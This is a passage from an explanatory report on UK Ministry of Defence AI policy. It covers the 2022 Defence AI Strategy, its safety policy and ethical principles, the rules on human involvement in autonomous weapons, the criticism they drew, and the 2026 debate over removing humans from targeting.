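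In late 2026, the centre has a supporting role. Under the arrangements Knighton described in June, the task force handles the most urgent operational problems, and the centre works with it to adopt new AI models and spread them through the forces. Knighton also promised a new strategic approach to AI later in the year, with plans for each part of defence. That approach could change the centre's role again.

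## What did the 2022 strategy and its safety policy say, and how much came from Sanders?

Sanders outlined the Defence AI Strategy more than a year before the Ministry of Defence published it. In a May 2021 speech to the RUSI conference, he named three principles that would guide it, Army Technology reported. The published strategy sets four objectives, and three of them are very close to his principles.

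| Sanders's principles, May 2021 | Strategy's objectives, June 2022 |
|---|---|
| No equivalent | Transform Defence into an "AI ready" organisation |
| Adopt and exploit AI for defence "at scale" | Adopt and exploit AI "at pace and scale" for Defence advantage |
| Catalyse and strengthen the UK defence and security ecosystem | Strengthen the UK's defence and security AI ecosystem |
| Shape the global development of AI to support "security, stability and democratic values" | Shape global AI developments to promote "security, stability and democratic values" |

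The match is too close to be chance, so the MOD must already have had roughly this plan by May 2021, when Sanders presented it. He may have helped to write the three principles, or Head Office may have given them to him for the speech.

The added objective covers skills, data and computing. The MOD promised an AI skills framework, a head of the AI profession based in the Defence AI Centre, more specialist reservists, and cloud computing for Secret data by the end of 2022. Sanders had been asking for much of this, so the addition is hardly a correction to his position.

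A second overlap is more striking. Sanders told the conference that AI would "expand the scale of attacks" and demand responses that would "tax the limits of human cognition". In the strategy's summary, the MOD wrote that new technologies "expand the scale of potential attacks" and are likely to "tax the limits of human understanding". The two passages draw on shared text, but it need not have been Sanders's. In the same part of the speech, he cited Eric Schmidt, who had just chaired an American government commission on AI, so the phrases may have originated in the US.

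### A year late, with a minister's name on it

Sanders had promised the strategy for the summer of 2021, but it came out in June 2022. Both documents show traces of the delay. The safety policy refers at one point to the "Defence AI Strategy 2021". The strategy lists initial operating capability for the Defence AI Centre among its immediate priorities, although, according to an earlier chapter, the centre had reached it in April 2022. Part of the text therefore probably dates from before April, when Sanders still led Strategic Command.

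No official reason for the delay is known. Work on the ethical principles may have taken longer than expected, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 would have given any defence ministry cause to reread its drafts. Ben Wallace, the Defence Secretary, opened his foreword with that invasion. He complained that people too often spoke of AI as a threat, and asked readers to think of the AI devices in their own homes before objecting to the same technology in defence. (A smart speaker that mishears its owner is not much of a guide to a missile that misidentifies a ship.)

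Wallace's signature made the strategy a ministerial document, and Sanders had by then moved to the Army.

### Who was responsible for what

"There is no single overall owner for AI in Defence," the MOD wrote in the strategy. It divided the work as follows:

- Head Office set policy and strategy, and the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), a policy team created in 2018, wrote the rules on developing and using AI.
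- The Defence AI Centre dealt with research, development and technical questions.
- Strategic Command made sure that AI systems worked together across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.
- The individual commands and equipment programmes delivered most of the actual projects.

The Second Permanent Secretary (the MOD's second most senior civil servant) and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff oversaw all this. Every command had six months to send them a formal response. The DAU was to lead an update of the whole strategy after two years.

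Strategic Command had one more task, which is the clearest official link between Sanders's old command and the safety policy. Head Office would lead on the overall policy and process for the "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible" approach. The command would lead "more detailed work amongst the community of military practitioners and operators", which meant working out how the general policy applied to the people using the systems. That work had yet to be done, and it fell to Hockenhull.

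The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows the same division a year later. Paul Lincoln, the Second Permanent Secretary, told peers that he had overall responsibility to ministers for implementing the strategy. Tom Copinger-Symes, the deputy commander of Strategic Command, said only that his command contained "many, not all" of the key elements of defence's approach to AI.

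### Safety through process

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the safety policy that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) published with the strategy, compares AI to electricity. It says that people planning a major system start with what they want it to do rather than debating whether anything electrical can be safe, because engineers will deal with the hazards during design, manufacture and use. The MOD wanted to think about AI in the same way, relying for safety on "Defence-wide processes" rather than "early self-imposed limitations", which it expected to be arbitrary and quickly out of date.

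This argument has some merit. A rule written in 2022 against a particular technique could easily have been useless by 2024, and image-recognition software that is harmless in a warehouse may be dangerous in a weapon. The MOD also accepted that some ideas might be impossible to deliver safely.

But electricity behaves the same way on every ship, and engineers can predict what it will do. The MOD's own list of problems with AI includes systems that act unpredictably in new surroundings or change as they learn. The policy describes the safety problem as broadly "not a new challenge for the Department", but the strategy says AI poses "fundamentally different testing and assurance challenges" and calls this a significant risk to the MOD's objectives. In 2022 the MOD was relying on processes it had not finished building, as the Defence Safety Authority, its internal regulator, had still to examine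 how to assure AI.

One of the existing processes was legal review. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), serving military lawyers at the MOD's doctrine centre do this in Britain, and their findings go into the instructions for using the weapon.

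The policy also introduced five ethical principles, which apply to everything from office software to weapons:

- Human-centricity: teams must assess a system's effects on people, including the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: humans must be clearly answerable for a system, and have defined means of controlling it, throughout its life.
- Understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
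- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must act to reduce unintended bias and harm.
- Reliability: systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The responsibility principle has the most force in practice. The officer or official formally responsible for a system should refuse to accept it unless satisfied that they can control it as much as the risk requires. Words like "appropriately" and "wherever possible" qualify much of the rest.

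Sanders does not appear to have originated the principles. The MOD wrote them with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, after consulting more than 100 experts and other interested people. That partnership had lasted 18 months by June 2022, according to the CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), so it began about five months before Sanders announced the strategy. The CDEI's summary of the fifth principle requires systems to be "demonstrably safe, reliable, robust and secure". The MOD's version omits the word "safe", perhaps because the department handled safety under separate regulations.

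An AI Ethics Advisory Panel of 15 people also helped. Its members included academics, a BAE Systems engineer and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. None was listed as holding a post in Strategic Command. The only general was Roly Walker, then on the central staff, who later succeeded Sanders as head of the Army. The panel could only advise, and it had no part in the policies on autonomous weapons or AI safety, where outside challenge would have been most useful.

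### Human involvement and the hypersonic missile

The central rule on weapons requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any that identify, select and attack targets. The MOD allowed people to meet this rule either by supervising the weapon in real time or by controlling it through operating limits set in advance.

Officials said that a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, for example, may need defences that detect a threat and open fire faster than a human could react. "Hypersonic" usually means at least five times the speed of sound, or about 1.7 kilometres a second. At that speed, a missile that the ship's radar first detects 50 kilometres away would arrive in about half a minute. In that time the system has to identify the object as real and hostile, calculate its path, and choose and fire an interceptor, which then needs time to reach the missile. If several missiles arrived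 together, a sailor asked to approve each shot would either delay the defence or press the button without checking.

Under the second method, the crew would make their decisions earlier. They might switch the system to automatic only when they expected an attack, and restrict it to objects above a certain speed, on a course towards the ship and inside a certain range. The machine would then choose and attack targets within those limits until an officer decided to switch it off. The MOD would count this as human control.

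If Sanders's "whip hand" meant control of this kind, humans can keep it without seeing the target before the weapon fires.

A ship at sea is also an easy case, because very little else flies at that speed towards a warship and few civilians are nearby. A drone that searches for vehicles near a village for an hour is a much harder case, because a tractor may look like a military truck and people may arrive after the operator has set the limits. The policy sets no minimum standard for such a weapon, for example on how large an area it may search or for how long. In September 2022 Baroness Goldie, answering for the government, said that officials and military colleagues were still working out what "context-appropriate human involvement" meant.

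### The rush to field AI

Sanders mostly warned about moving too slowly. The MOD repeated that warning in the strategy and wanted to develop, test and deploy algorithms faster than its adversaries, in some cases within hours. But it also wrote that some systems would "simply malfunction", especially if forces compromised safety standards "in the rush to field new battlefield capability". It added that less human involvement could create "spirals of violence and escalation".

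These warnings come from a chapter on international stability, so they may have been aimed at rival armies at least as much as Britain's own. In the chapters on British adoption, the MOD wrote plenty about testing but did not say when a commander should accept a delay for safety. It even described its "immediate challenge" as ensuring that ethical issues and the policies around them did not impede legitimate development. An official could cite the strategy to justify either hurrying or waiting.

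The more cautious passages have at least one known outside source. Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues commented on drafts, as they disclosed in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, a response written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They said several of the commitments reflected their recommendations, including one to consider "extreme and even existential risks". Sanders's known statements from 2021 contain nothing like that passage.

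### The critics and the MOD's replies

Whittlestone and colleagues were therefore friendly critics, but they had serious doubts. They thought existing safety rules would often be too weak for modern AI, whose behaviour is harder to test than that of ordinary software. They asked how the MOD would reconcile its demand for speed with the need for new tests, and suggested that "strategic patience" might serve it better in some cases. They also wanted it to set some red lines in advance. They pointed out that a simple statistical model that stays fixed after training carries very different risks from a system that keeps learning in service.

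Campaigners focused on the weapons rule. In Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the admission that there were things machines should not do, but said the policy lacked detail.

A House of Lords committee pressed the same point in December 2023 in its report "Proceed with Caution". It wanted the government to define a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from its operator. Ministers refused, arguing in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning such weapons, which Britain's adversaries would ignore. They also objected that the committee's definition was based on what a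 machine could do, so it might cover a weapon whose controls prevented it from ever acting alone.

The second objection is fair. The first is about diplomatic tactics, and it leaves the government in an odd position. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK government said it had no fully autonomous weapons, "meaning weapons that operate without context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. This is effectively a definition, but "context appropriate human involvement" has no fixed minimum. The ship's automatic defences would pass the government's test but might well fail the committee's if shooting down an uncrewed missile counts as lethal force.

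The MOD conceded more on other points. It agreed that operators needed proper training and that a weapon might need a new legal review after a major software update. It said that a battle at sea might justify more autonomy than fighting in a city. The committee had not yet found the transparency that the government claimed. The MOD accepted that it had "more to do" and promised to publish the ethics panel's minutes.

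In 2025 Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, criticised the change of tone between the 2022 policy and the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, which called for forces "ten times more lethal" and a £1 billion "digital targeting web" linking sensors to weapons. In *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, she argued that such a web could leave soldiers minutes or seconds to judge whether a proposed target was lawful. The law requires attackers to take every feasible precaution to spare civilians, and she doubted that people could do so at that speed.

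Later that month Luke Pollard, then the armed forces minister, told the Commons that compliance with humanitarian law was "absolutely essential", according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He restated the duty Schwarz had described, but she had asked how soldiers could carry it out. A legal review before a weapon enters service cannot answer that, because the answer depends on how much time and information soldiers have when they use the weapon.

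### From policy to practice, and the 2026 argument

The MOD's main attempt to turn the principles into working rules was "Dependable AI in Defence", a directive it issued in 2024 as JSP 936. (Joint Service Publications, or JSPs, apply across the whole of defence.) In its reply to the Lords that February, the MOD had said the directive would set out who was accountable, which processes teams had to follow and how they should report. Before the directive, teams had the principles but no comprehensive instructions for applying them. The CDEI had studied how three research projects were trying to apply the principles, and the ethics panel discussed its findings in September 2023.

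The policy was still in force in late May 2026, when Al Carns, by then the armed forces minister, appeared to question it after a drone summit in Latvia. He said there must be a human in the loop, but that forces needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because adversaries would not care about having one. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported his remarks, and also that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional.

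Carns insisted that his view fitted existing policy, and pointed out that some British missiles already flew forward, identified targets and struck them. On a literal reading he had a good case, because a "human in the loop" usually means a person who approves each attack, and the 2022 policy never required that. Making human involvement optional would not fit the policy, which rules out weapons without context-appropriate human involvement. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no specific British commitment explicitly banned taking humans out of targeting decisions, but that doing so could put existing legal frameworks under significant pressure.

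An accident that month showed how limits set in advance might fail. On 7 May, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials said one theory in the Latvian military was that jamming had disrupted the drones and they had locked on to the wrong site by themselves. If that is right, the drones attacked a site in Latvia, a NATO member that supports Ukraine, even though people had chosen a Russian target.

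Carns resigned on 11 June in a dispute over defence funding (News On AIR, *UK Armed Forces Minister Al Carns resigns over defence funding dispute*, 2026), so we can't infer anything about the policy on AI from his departure. In February, the government had already begun reviewing the regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems.

The MOD has since replaced the ethics panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and ministers have given the new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce £100 million and exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls", according to the campaign group Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. Those exemptions may cover only budgets and contracts. If they also cover testing or safety approval, they matter a great deal, because in 2022 the MOD chose to rely on its processes for safety instead of setting limits at the start.
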